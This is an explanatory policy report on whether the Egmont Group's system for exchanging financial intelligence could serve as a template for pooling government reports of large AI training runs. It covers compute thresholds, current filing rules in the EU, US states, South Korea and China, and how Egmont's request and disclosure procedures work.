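# The Egmont Group of financial intelligence units as a template for pooling reports of AI training runs

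## What is the Egmont Group, and why compare it with the reporting of AI training runs?

The Egmont Group is an international association of financial intelligence units (FIUs), the national agencies that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions, analyse them and pass the results to police, prosecutors and other authorities. It gives its 186 members a secure network for exchanging information, sets rules for what a member may do with information from abroad, and can suspend members that break those rules. Banks send their reports to the national units, not to Egmont, and one unit sees another's information only when the other agrees to send it.

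Governments that regulate AI have started to face a similar problem. Some require, or have proposed to require, a notice when someone trains an AI model above a set size, and the computers used for the training may be in more than one country. Whether Egmont is a usable template for pooling these notices depends first on how it works for banks.

### One payment, two countries

Suppose a café in Antwerp pays far more cash into its account than it could plausibly earn, and within days sends most of the money to a company account in Singapore. The bank's staff cannot prove a crime, but they do not need proof to report the transactions. Under the international standard, which the Egmont Group summarises on its website, a bank must promptly file a suspicious transaction report with the FIU once it suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that money comes from crime or is linked to terrorist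 financing.

The Belgian FIU compares the report with information it already holds. The Egmont Group's charter (2025) defines an FIU as a national centre that receives and analyses such reports and passes on the results. The unit should be able to ask the bank further questions and should have timely access to financial, administrative and police records. So the analysts might find an earlier report on the same owner from a different bank, or a company register entry that does not match the explanation given. Many units can also postpone or suspend a transaction. According to the Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025*, 97 of the 139 units that answered a 2025 questionnaire have this power. If the analysis strengthens the suspicion, the FIU sends it to a prosecutor, who decides whether to open a case.

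But the money from the café's account went to an account in Singapore. The Belgian bank knows which account received it, though not who controls that account or where the money went next. A bank in Singapore has that information and reports to Singapore's FIU, so the Belgian unit asks Singapore's unit for it over the Egmont Secure Web, the group's encrypted network. Singapore's unit might instead have noticed the incoming money first and written to Belgium without being asked, which is called a spontaneous disclosure. Either way, the Belgian unit needs the consent of Singapore's unit before it can pass what it learns to its own prosecutor.

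By the Egmont Group's count, member FIUs received about 22.6 million suspicious transaction reports in 2024 and sent one another 22,625 requests for information, or roughly one request for every thousand reports. A single request can cover more than fifty people or companies, so the ratio somewhat understates how much they ask one another, but the great majority of reports never lead to a question abroad.

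### From thirteen agencies to 186

The group is named after the Egmont Palace in Brussels, where FIUs held their first international meeting on 9 June 1995. It began as an informal forum of thirteen units with no charter. The Secure Web, a shared network for exchanging information, opened two years later. The group adopted a charter and established a permanent secretariat, in Canada, only in 2007. This might encourage anyone hoping to copy Egmont, since its members exchanged information over the network for a decade before they had a charter.

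Membership rose from 151 to 182 in the ten years to the 2024–2025 annual report. It reached 186 in July 2026, when the units of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Madagascar and Rwanda joined, according to the Egmont Group's *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2026). The group's website still gives the older figure of 182. The heads of all the member units form the governing body, the Heads of FIU, which decides by consensus.

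The members are not all the same kind of agency. An administrative FIU sits in a ministry, a central bank or an office of its own, and acts as a buffer between the banks and the police. A law enforcement FIU is part of the police, and a judicial FIU is part of a prosecutor's office. Of the 139 units that answered the questionnaire, 102 were administrative, 18 belonged to law enforcement, 2 were judicial and 17 were a mixture. The Egmont Group lists the nature of the units among the obstacles to cooperation, along with legal restrictions. An administrative unit that sends a file to a police unit is giving it directly to people who may be able to open a criminal investigation, and the sender's own law may not allow that without further steps.

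### Training runs and the reports they produce

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. People in the field measure its size in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Whoever owns the computers can estimate the total without looking at the model. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out the calculation:

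FLOP = peak operations per second of one chip × share of that peak actually used × seconds of use × number of chips

Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of their peak for thirty days, perform about 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this is the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used a threshold ten times higher.

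Many developers rent their chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses the term "compute provider" for any company that gives others access to computing power, mostly cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies bill by the hour of chip use, so they already have the numbers needed for the calculation above. A government can therefore ask the developer, the compute provider or both for a notice. Either notice is called a training-run report here, and the national authority that receives it, where one exists, is called a compute regulator.

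The provider's report covers only the provider's own machines. If a developer rents half its chips from a company in one country and half from a company in another, each provider sees only half the run, and each country's compute regulator may receive a report of half the run or no report. In the example above, each half would fall well short of 10^25. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judge in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a run spread over one company's data centers is fairly easy to spot because the company can see all of them, while a run spread over several companies is hard to see whole. They liken deliberately splitting a run to "structuring", which means breaking up payments to stay below a reporting limit. Banks in the United States, for example, must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers bring in slightly less to avoid a report.

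An honest developer's report would give the full total, so a split run is mainly a problem when the developer hides something or when neither country's law reaches it. A government can also be left uninformed when no one is evading the rules. Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers*, a 2023 news report, gives the example of a Middle Eastern company that builds a large language model on Amazon's cloud. A reporting rule would give the American authorities early warning. Neighbouring countries might care more about the model, but they would get no warning unless Washington passed the report on.

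It is uncertain how often any of this would come up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international rules can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. With so few developers to watch, a regulator might do better to question them directly than to build an exchange network. Several of them also run their own data centers, so the developer and the compute provider are the same company. Heim and colleagues warn that close partners have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. Pooling reports from several countries, so that officials can compare them or add them up, does not correct a report that was false when it arrived.

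Another difference from banking is that a suspicious transaction report records somebody's judgement that something looks wrong, whereas a report that a training run has passed 10^25 FLOP records only the run's size. It is more like a threshold report, which a bank files for every transaction above a fixed amount, however innocent. Egmont's members received 852 million threshold reports in 2024. Some proposals for compute are closer to suspicion-based reporting. Egan and Heim would have providers report customers that match a government's "high-risk" profile, and Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, which is almost the wording of the bank standard. The choice between the two kinds of report affects whether Egmont is a good model, because its members' exchanges usually begin with a suspicion about a particular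 person or company.

### Who has compared the two

The comparison between banks and compute providers goes back at least to 2023. Egan and Heim mainly borrow the "know your customer" rule, which requires a bank to establish who its clients are and who really owns them. Under a similar rule, a compute provider would identify any company that wants chips above the threshold, along with its directors and owners, ask what the chips are for, and watch for use that does not match the answer. Egan and Heim also take a warning from the history of bank reporting. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

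The US Commerce Department took up part of this in January 2024, when it proposed that cloud companies collect information on foreign customers. GZERO Media's *Banking rules are coming to AI* explained the plan to general readers by comparing it to the Bank Secrecy Act. Later writers mostly treat borrowing from financial regulation as natural. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls customer checks for computing "a natural extension of its success in finance". "Success" is generous, given that Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. But *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points to a 2024 analysis by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which found customer checks for cloud providers incompatible with other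 rules, such as those on privacy.

All of this concerns reporting by a company to its own government. Much less has been written about sharing between governments, and that work usually draws on a different body, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) names FATF as one precedent for an organisation that would harmonise AI rules. Egan and Heim want a similar body for computing, as do Heim and colleagues, who expect it to help with information sharing too. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because most governments want to stop organised crime and terrorist financing, but some may prefer loose AI rules that attract investment.

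Heim and colleagues also describe something close to the Egmont arrangement, without making the comparison. They suggest that the United States could avoid a fight over privacy with its allies by letting compute providers report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, on condition that this government exchanges some information with Washington. They leave the terms of that exchange to further research.

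Egmont itself gets very little attention. Egan and Heim mention it in one sentence of a box on lessons from finance, as a group of (at the time) 166 units that share intelligence and expertise, but they model their proposed international body for computing on FATF. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, likewise cites FATF's recommendations as the financial parallel to limits on how much a customer may use a model. The nearest recent proposal for pooling, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, is a platform on which cloud providers would share information with each other to catch customers who spread their work over several companies. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post whose author calls the idea "very raw", proposes detecting large training runs by combining public data, such as building permits and electricity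 use, with no confidential exchange between governments.

No published work appears to examine whether Egmont's own rules would suit training-run reports. Writers who want an international model beyond FATF tend to turn to arms control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, for instance, would model its oversight body on the International Atomic Energy Agency or its chemical-weapons counterpart, with central registries and inspectors. Egmont is far more modest, since its members keep their own files and answer one another's questions. Governments that would never open their data centers to foreign inspectors might conceivably accept that much, which is a reason to take the model seriously, though it doesn't prove that the model would work.

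Three features of the Egmont Group matter most for the comparison. The first is its network, the Egmont Secure Web, which every member may use and is expected to use under the charter. But a network on which units mostly discuss people they already suspect may be poorly suited to finding a training run that nobody has noticed. The second is prior consent, which means that a unit needs the sender's permission to pass information to another authority or use it for a new purpose (together called onward use). Onward use would be a sensitive matter with AI. Egan and Heim, for example, would house the American compute regulator in the Department of Commerce and have it work closely with the Department of Defense, and a foreign government could reasonably want a say in who reads its reports there. The third is suspension, by which a member that breaks the rules loses its good standing. The threat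 is effective as long as members need the group more than the group needs them, but a few countries host so much computing power that a similar group for AI could easily need them more than they need it.

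## Which training-run reports do governments collect, and who holds them?

As of December 2026, only the European Union appears to legally require developers to tell an authority how large a training run is. South Korea, California and China require other documents from AI companies, and New York will from January 2027. The US government collected training-run reports for about a year and stopped in January 2025. No government appears to require compute providers to report their customers' runs, although those reports would matter most when a developer hides a run by splitting it between countries.

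### The European Union's notice

Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, the developer of a general-purpose model (the "provider" in the Act's terms) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the threshold unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

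The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when the two-week notice period begins. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the notice is due within two weeks, so the Commission may hear of a run before it begins. If the estimate falls short, the developer has to keep counting during training and afterwards, since later rounds of training add to the total. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

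The notice itself is short. It should give the estimated total in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how the developer arrived at it. One method is the chip-based formula given earlier. The other works from the design of the model, usually with a rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer who uses this second method need not mention chips or data centers. The guidelines' list of contents for a notice does not include where the run takes place or who owns the computers, so a regulator abroad could not easily match a European notice to activity at a data center in its own country.

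Some developers will hand over much more. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the European Commission strongly advises any developer that does so to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training techniques and forecast or actual test scores, and to explain how it selected and processed the data. These are among the details a developer would least want a foreign government to see, so two notices about runs of the same size may differ greatly in sensitivity.

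The duty depends on where the developer offers the model, not where it trains it. A company that trains in Texas and sells in France must notify the Commission, while one that trains in Finland and offers its model only in Asia probably need not. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty also covers some models that a company uses only internally, if they are essential to a service it provides to others or affect the rights of people in the Union. It does not seem to cover a model that a laboratory outside Europe keeps for its own research. The FAQ also says that a company that retrains somebody else's model becomes a provider in its own right if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, so anyone who put over 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP into modifying the model in the example above would also have to notify the Commission.

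The notices go to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, though national authorities can ask it to use its powers on their behalf. The EU would therefore have one agency in an exchange of training-run reports. For anti-money-laundering work, each of the 27 EU countries has its own FIU and its own seat in the Egmont Group.

The AI Office acquired its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists them: the office can demand information and access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. In the previous year, developers had to notify the Commission, but it could not punish them for failing to do so. The same page says that the office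 received information from developers during that year, but not how many notices this included. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission also has a legal basis for sharing the information it holds with regulators outside the EU. The Act's confidentiality article (*Article 78*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with those regulators where this is necessary and a confidentiality agreement with the other country guarantees adequate protection. Some of the information will be public anyway, because the Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets.

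### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which developers must file certain reports, but it doesn't require them to report training runs. A company counts as a "frontier developer" once it has begun training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, yet it doesn't have to tell the state that training has begun.

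A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, including the release date, languages and intended uses. The report doesn't have to give a FLOP figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

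An official in Sacramento who read all of this would learn a good deal about how a company views the dangers of its models, but might not know that the company was three weeks into a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in two countries.

The European rules separate these filings more clearly. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists notifications, serious-incident reports, and safety frameworks with their accompanying model reports as separate submissions that developers send through one secure platform. A safety framework covers the company's general approach and might stay the same from one run to the next. Developers file an incident report only after something has gone wrong. Technical documentation is the closest to a training-run report, since it covers the training process, computing resources and energy used, but the developer keeps it on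 file until the AI Office asks for it. An exchange designed for training-run reports would have little use for safety frameworks or incident reports, and could obtain technical documentation only if the AI Office had already requested it.

California's law also limits who may see the filings. According to the text on the legal database CounselStack, the state may share incident reports and employees' warnings with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but foreign regulators are not listed. The provision does not authorize sharing the quarterly summaries of internal risk, even with the federal government. The law does not explicitly ban sending them abroad, but an official would need some other legal authority to do so.

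New York's RAISE Act follows California's law on most points. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The threshold is again 10^26 FLOP. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

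Three provisions make New York a more plausible partner than California. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the office send incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities at their discretion". A foreign regulator is arguably a governmental entity, though no court or official has yet had reason to decide. Large developers must also file a statement naming their business addresses and, if they are privately held, anyone who owns 5 percent or more. This is due before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement identifies the company but does not describe the run, so it resembles what a bank learns when it opens an account. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could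 perhaps introduce a true training-run report without new legislation.

Putting the new office in the Department of Financial Services suits the comparison with Egmont, because the department already supervises how banks in New York guard against money laundering and the office will have colleagues who know suspicious transaction reports well. The American FIU, however, is a different agency, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which is part of the US Treasury.

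### South Korea, China, Britain and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by government decree, which is 10^26 FLOP, with some further conditions. Companies responsible for such systems have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These results concern risk management and need not be submitted before or during training. But since the duty depends on a FLOP figure, a company has to calculate that figure, and the ministry could presumably ask for it. The article contains no provision on sharing the results with other governments. The ministry has said that it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

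China's system applies to services offered to the public and has no compute threshold. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The algorithm filing includes the company's name, the type of algorithm, its field of application and a self-assessment. Companies have registered hundreds of generative AI services. The measures cover even a small public chatbot, but not a very large model whose developer does not offer it to the public in China. The measures require officials to keep trade secrets confidential and do not provide for sharing filings with foreign regulators.

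The regulator therefore holds a large archive, but of a different kind. It could probably tell a foreign counterpart that a certain Chinese company offers a certain model, but the filings might not include how many FLOP went into training it.

Britain and Japan seem to have no compulsory reports of training runs. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and may learn about forthcoming models that way, but a company can decline. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 calls for businesses to cooperate with the government and lets ministries gather information and give guidance, but it has no compute threshold or penalties. Either country could attend an exchange as an observer, or share what companies have told it voluntarily if those companies agree, but neither could promise to have a report on a given run.

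### The American reports that stopped

The United States required the fullest training-run reports of any government to date. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were training, or planning to train, models with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their training activities and how they protected them from theft, say who owned and possessed the model weights (the parameters of a trained model), and give the results of safety tests.

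A separate rule required anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and total computing power. A cluster of exactly that size, running at 40 percent of its peak for thirty days, performs about 10^26 operations, which was the reporting threshold for training runs. Officials would therefore know of most single sites where a reportable run could finish within a month.

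In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed to make this routine. Companies would notify the bureau each quarter if they had carried out a run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months, and the bureau would then send them questions to answer within 30 days. These reports come closest to what an international exchange would need, because they cover individual runs, including planned ones. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau appears never to have finalized the proposal.

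The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers. They would also have had to report within 15 days any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The report would have named the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end of the run and the type of chip, which is far more than the European notice contains. The identity checks rested partly on an executive order from January 2021, so the revocation of Biden's order did not automatically invalidate them. But Commerce appears never to have made this rule final either.

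Under the two proposals, the government would usually have received only one report per run, because the quarterly reports covered American developers and the cloud reports covered foreign customers. It could therefore seldom have checked a developer's report against a cloud company's. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify and keep records on any customer, including domestic ones, buying enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

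The old federal reports would also have been hard to share. The government collected them under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it demand information from industry. The law restricts disclosure of confidential business information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defense. If the federal government had joined an exchange in 2024, it would probably have needed a presidential decision or the companies' permission to send much of what it held.

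### What Congress might bring back

Eleven AI bills passed committee in Congress over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to be more transparent, report incidents and submit to outside audits. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill on reporting models' dangerous capabilities. Another House bill, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI, Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.

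*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). An earlier bill from the two senators, introduced in September 2025, would have required developers to submit their most advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme.

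These measures mostly concern what a model can do once it exists. They may affect an exchange more by displacing state laws than by creating new reports. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and a bipartisan House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, California's and New York's offices could stop receiving filings before they are invited to share them. Even without an override, both states can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, and might then no longer receive those reports.

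The proposal with the clearest need for training-run reports comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A government cannot block a run that it learns about only afterwards, so such a law would need some form of advance notice. It would presumably also need updates during training, since a run can turn out larger than planned. The plan's political prospects are uncertain. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

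### Which agencies could join an exchange

The table lists the authorities that receive compulsory filings from AI developers, or will from January 2027. None of the filings comes from compute providers.

| Authority | Who files, and when | Contents | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, within two weeks of passing the threshold or knowing they will | FLOP total and how the developer estimated it | Yes, under a confidentiality agreement |
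| South Korea: Ministry of Science and ICT | Companies with systems above 10^26 FLOP that meet further conditions | Results of risk management | Article 32 does not mention it |
| California: Office of Emergency Services | Developers above 10^26 FLOP: incidents within 15 days; large developers also every three months | Incidents; risks from internal use | Foreign bodies not among the listed recipients |
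| New York: office in the Department of Financial Services (from January 2027) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP: incidents within 72 hours; large developers also every three months | Incidents; risks from internal use; ownership | Possibly, as "other governmental entities" |
| China: Cyberspace Administration | Companies offering certain AI services to the public; no FLOP threshold | Algorithm details; security assessment | No provision for it |

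On a strict count, only the AI Office could join today, because no other agency receives reports that state the size of a training run. South Korea's ministry could be a second member if it asked companies for FLOP figures, which it does not routinely receive. Counting every authority in the table gives five from January, but two of them are in American states that may have no authority to deal with foreign governments on such matters. The US federal government would be the most useful member because so many of the largest developers are American, but it currently has no compulsory training-run reports to contribute.

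The possible members also have little information they could send one another. The AI Office could tell the Korean government that a company had notified it of a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and how the company had calculated that figure. The Korean government might reply with the company's account of its risk management, if the model was large enough to fall under Korean law. Since the Korean threshold is ten times the European one, many runs would appear only in the AI Office's files.

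The members would also receive most of their reports from the same companies. A leading American developer that sells its models worldwide will file in Brussels, Sacramento and, where the Korean conditions apply, Seoul. If the AI Office wants to know more about such a developer's run, it can demand the information directly, under threat of a fine, which is likely to be quicker than asking another government. An exchange would be more useful for developers that one member regulates and another does not, such as a Chinese company with no customers in Europe. The Cyberspace Administration probably holds the most information on those companies, but its filings contain less about the size of a run than those of any other authority in the table.

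## How does information travel through the Egmont Secure Web?

Information travels through the Egmont Secure Web mostly by encrypted email, one message at a time. An FIU that needs a fact from abroad writes to the unit most likely to have it, an analyst there looks it up, and the unit replies over the same network. The suspicious transaction reports stay in each country's database.

Two documents govern the exchange. The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) are binding, and a member that seriously breaks them can be put through the Support and Compliance Process, Egmont's procedure for helping and, as a last resort, punishing members. Its *Operational Guidance for FIU Activities and the Exchange of Information* (2024) describes good practice that members are free to depart from. Even in the Principles, the usual verb is "should",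 and members are only encouraged to meet the time limit for a first reply.

### Writing a request

Suppose the café in Antwerp deposited €600,000 in cash over five months and sent €550,000 of it to the company account in Singapore. An analyst at the Belgian FIU first has to decide whether to write to Singapore's FIU. According to *Effective informal operational and strategic information exchange* (2025), a practical guide for FIUs by the Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC, the analyst should send a request only if there are grounds to expect that the answer will help the case and that the other unit will reply well and in time. A unit known for slow answers may therefore receive fewer requests, regardless of what information it holds.

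The case here is strong enough, so the analyst writes a request. Under the Egmont Group's Principles, it should give the reason for asking and, as far as possible, what the Belgian unit will use the answer for. It should also describe the case and its possible link with Singapore, which here is that the money went there. The questions should be specific and go no further than the case needs. The analyst might ask who owns the company, who can operate the account and where the €550,000 went next, but would need a separate justification to ask for ten years of statements.

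The Egmont Group's guidance also lists names and dates of birth, account numbers, the grounds for suspicion, and whether the unit is asking for itself or on behalf of the police or another agency. A template form has space for all of this. A compute regulator could use nearly the same form, with the developer in place of the café's owner and a data center in place of the account. The regulator would struggle to state grounds for suspicion, because training a large model is legal and usually innocent.

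If some of the money may still be in Singapore, the analyst can mark the request urgent and explain why. The Belgian unit could also ask its counterpart to hold the funds, though Egmont suggests first checking whether the other unit has that power. Under the guidance, urgent requests are meant to be exceptions, because the label stops working if everyone uses it. When two units disagree about whether a request is urgent, they are supposed to discuss it.

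Now suppose the café also sent small sums to Malta and Dubai. The analyst may write to all three units at once, but must explain what connects the case to those countries. The Principles discourage sending a request to a long list of units unless the sender can justify the link to every recipient. The Belgian unit should not, for example, ask every other member whether anyone has heard of the café's owner. This spares analysts from having to handle many speculative requests, but the sender must already have some idea where to ask.

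Some countries' laws also require two units to sign a written agreement, called a memorandum of understanding, before they may exchange information. Egmont prefers that its members do without one, but it offers a model text for those that can't. Members signed 41 of these agreements at the 2023 plenary, according to the Egmont Group's *Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2023), and 47 at the July 2025 plenary. So after thirty years, membership alone still doesn't allow every pair of units to exchange information. The EU's AI Office would start from a similar position, since the AI Act requires a confidentiality agreement with each foreign country.

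### Searching for the answer

Ideally, someone at Singapore's unit checks the Secure Web every day and acknowledges the request, giving both units' case numbers and the contact details of the analyst handling it. The Egmont Group's Principles encourage at least an interim, partial or negative response within 30 business days, or about six weeks. The non-binding guidance suggests a full response within one month if possible, or longer if the unit has to consult outside databases or other organisations. Neither document sets a fixed deadline for the full response. For an urgent request, the unit should do its best to meet the sender's requested date.

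A six-week deadline for replies may be tolerable for questions about money that has already moved, but it would often be too slow for a training run. The run of about 10^25 FLOP described earlier takes thirty days on ten thousand chips, so it could finish before the first reply was due. Compute regulators that wanted to act during a run would need a much shorter deadline, or would need to receive reports before training began.

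Singapore's unit should search as it would for a case of its own and pass on everything it finds, subject to any restrictions that either unit imposes. That can include police files and company records as well as bank reports. The guidance advises it to check with the Belgian unit before approaching the bank, in case doing so would disturb the Belgian inquiry. If the search will take a while, it should send what it already has and say when to expect the rest.

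This obligation to search requires more than sharing records a unit already holds, and some units can't fully meet it. The evaluators' recommendations in the Egmont Group's *Enhancing the effectiveness of the AML/CFT mechanism through a horizontal analysis* (2025) include wider powers for FIUs to question a financial institution without a suspicious transaction report. A unit that lacks this power may be unable to question a bank that noticed nothing suspicious, even when a foreign unit asks it to. Compute regulators would have the same difficulty if they could read the reports they received but had no right to question a compute provider.

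Singapore's unit states in its reply what the Belgian unit may do with the information, since any onward use needs its consent. The guidance also suggests that Singapore's unit keep a record of the question, so that it can recognise related reports that arrive later and send them on. This would be useful for training runs, because a developer's first estimate may be wrong and a second report may arrive months later.

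### When a unit may refuse

The Egmont Group rules out four excuses:

- The case also involves tax.
- The country's laws require banks to keep their clients' affairs secret. Information protected by lawyers' professional secrecy is an exception.
- The country has its own investigation under way, unless helping would impede it.
- The two units are different kinds of agency, for example because one belongs to the police and the other to a ministry.

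A unit may refuse a request if the requesting unit cannot protect the information, does not reciprocate, or has repeatedly cooperated badly. It has to justify the refusal, and under the guidance, the explanation should be detailed enough for the requesting unit to understand.

The ban on refusing requests because of bank secrecy is probably the most valuable of these rules, and compute regulators would need a similar one for trade secrets. Training-run reports may contain trade secrets, so a regulator allowed to refuse requests on that ground could refuse most of them. But trade secrecy might be harder to override than bank secrecy, since a foreign government could have national companies that would profit from the details.

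The Egmont Group's documents leave unclear what reciprocity requires. Its guidance states that two units need not have access to the same information, so a unit with few records can still be a good partner if it uses the powers it has. The practical guide by Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC defines reciprocity as the capacity and practice of obtaining and sharing "similar information". On the first reading, the AI Office could exchange its FLOP figures for South Korea's accounts of risk management without trouble, but on the second, either side could complain that it was giving more than it got.

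After the exchange, the Belgian unit should tell Singapore's how it used the answer, if asked and where possible. If it can't, it should explain why, according to the guidance. Without feedback on whether an answer helped, analysts have little basis for improving the next one.

### Information that nobody requested

A spontaneous disclosure, such as an unprompted message from Singapore's unit about the café's €550,000, skips most of this. The Egmont Group encourages these disclosures and does not require the recipient to respond. When a disclosure leads to a successful investigation or prosecution, the recipient should try to report that it was useful.

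The sender decides what is relevant, which is both the method's strength and its main weakness. Belgium may learn of something it would never have thought to ask about, but it may also receive a lot of unwanted information from units that pass on anything mentioning a Belgian name. The Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC guide acknowledges that the value of a disclosure is hard to judge in advance, and recommends that units talk informally beforehand about what interests them.

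Spontaneous disclosure might suit compute regulators better than requests do. A national FIU can receive far more reports than its analysts could forward by hand, so it has to choose which to send. So few companies train models above 10^25 FLOP that the AI Office could write to a foreign regulator about every notice from a company based in that regulator's country, even if it suspected nothing. The foreign regulator would still depend on the AI Office to recognise which notices concerned it, and the European notice does not have to state where the run takes place.

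### Who owns and runs the network

The charter describes the Secure Web as an electronic collaboration system owned by all the members. Members can use it to exchange messages and to access shared material such as recorded seminars and training videos. It isn't a pooled database, and exchanging information about cases is still labour-intensive. The Egmont Group's 2024 *Request for Proposals* for an automated matching tool described secure exchange as "mainly done manually through email messaging".

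For much of its history the network depended on the American FIU, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN decided which units could connect, and each unit then chose which of its staff could log in. FinCEN's *ESW PIA*, a privacy assessment archived online in 2008, described the system as only a medium for transmission. Messages stayed on it for a few minutes to a few days, until an analyst collected them, and only authorised analysts could decrypt them. FinCEN was still responsible for assessing the system's effects on privacy in 2016, when it issued the *Egmont Secure Website (ESW) Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)*.

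On 5 July 2023 the Heads of FIU approved a move to a new system, which the Egmont Group launched the same year and manages itself. By late 2024 the group had moved its IT to the cloud. The charter now calls it crucial for the organisation to own a secure and reliable system.

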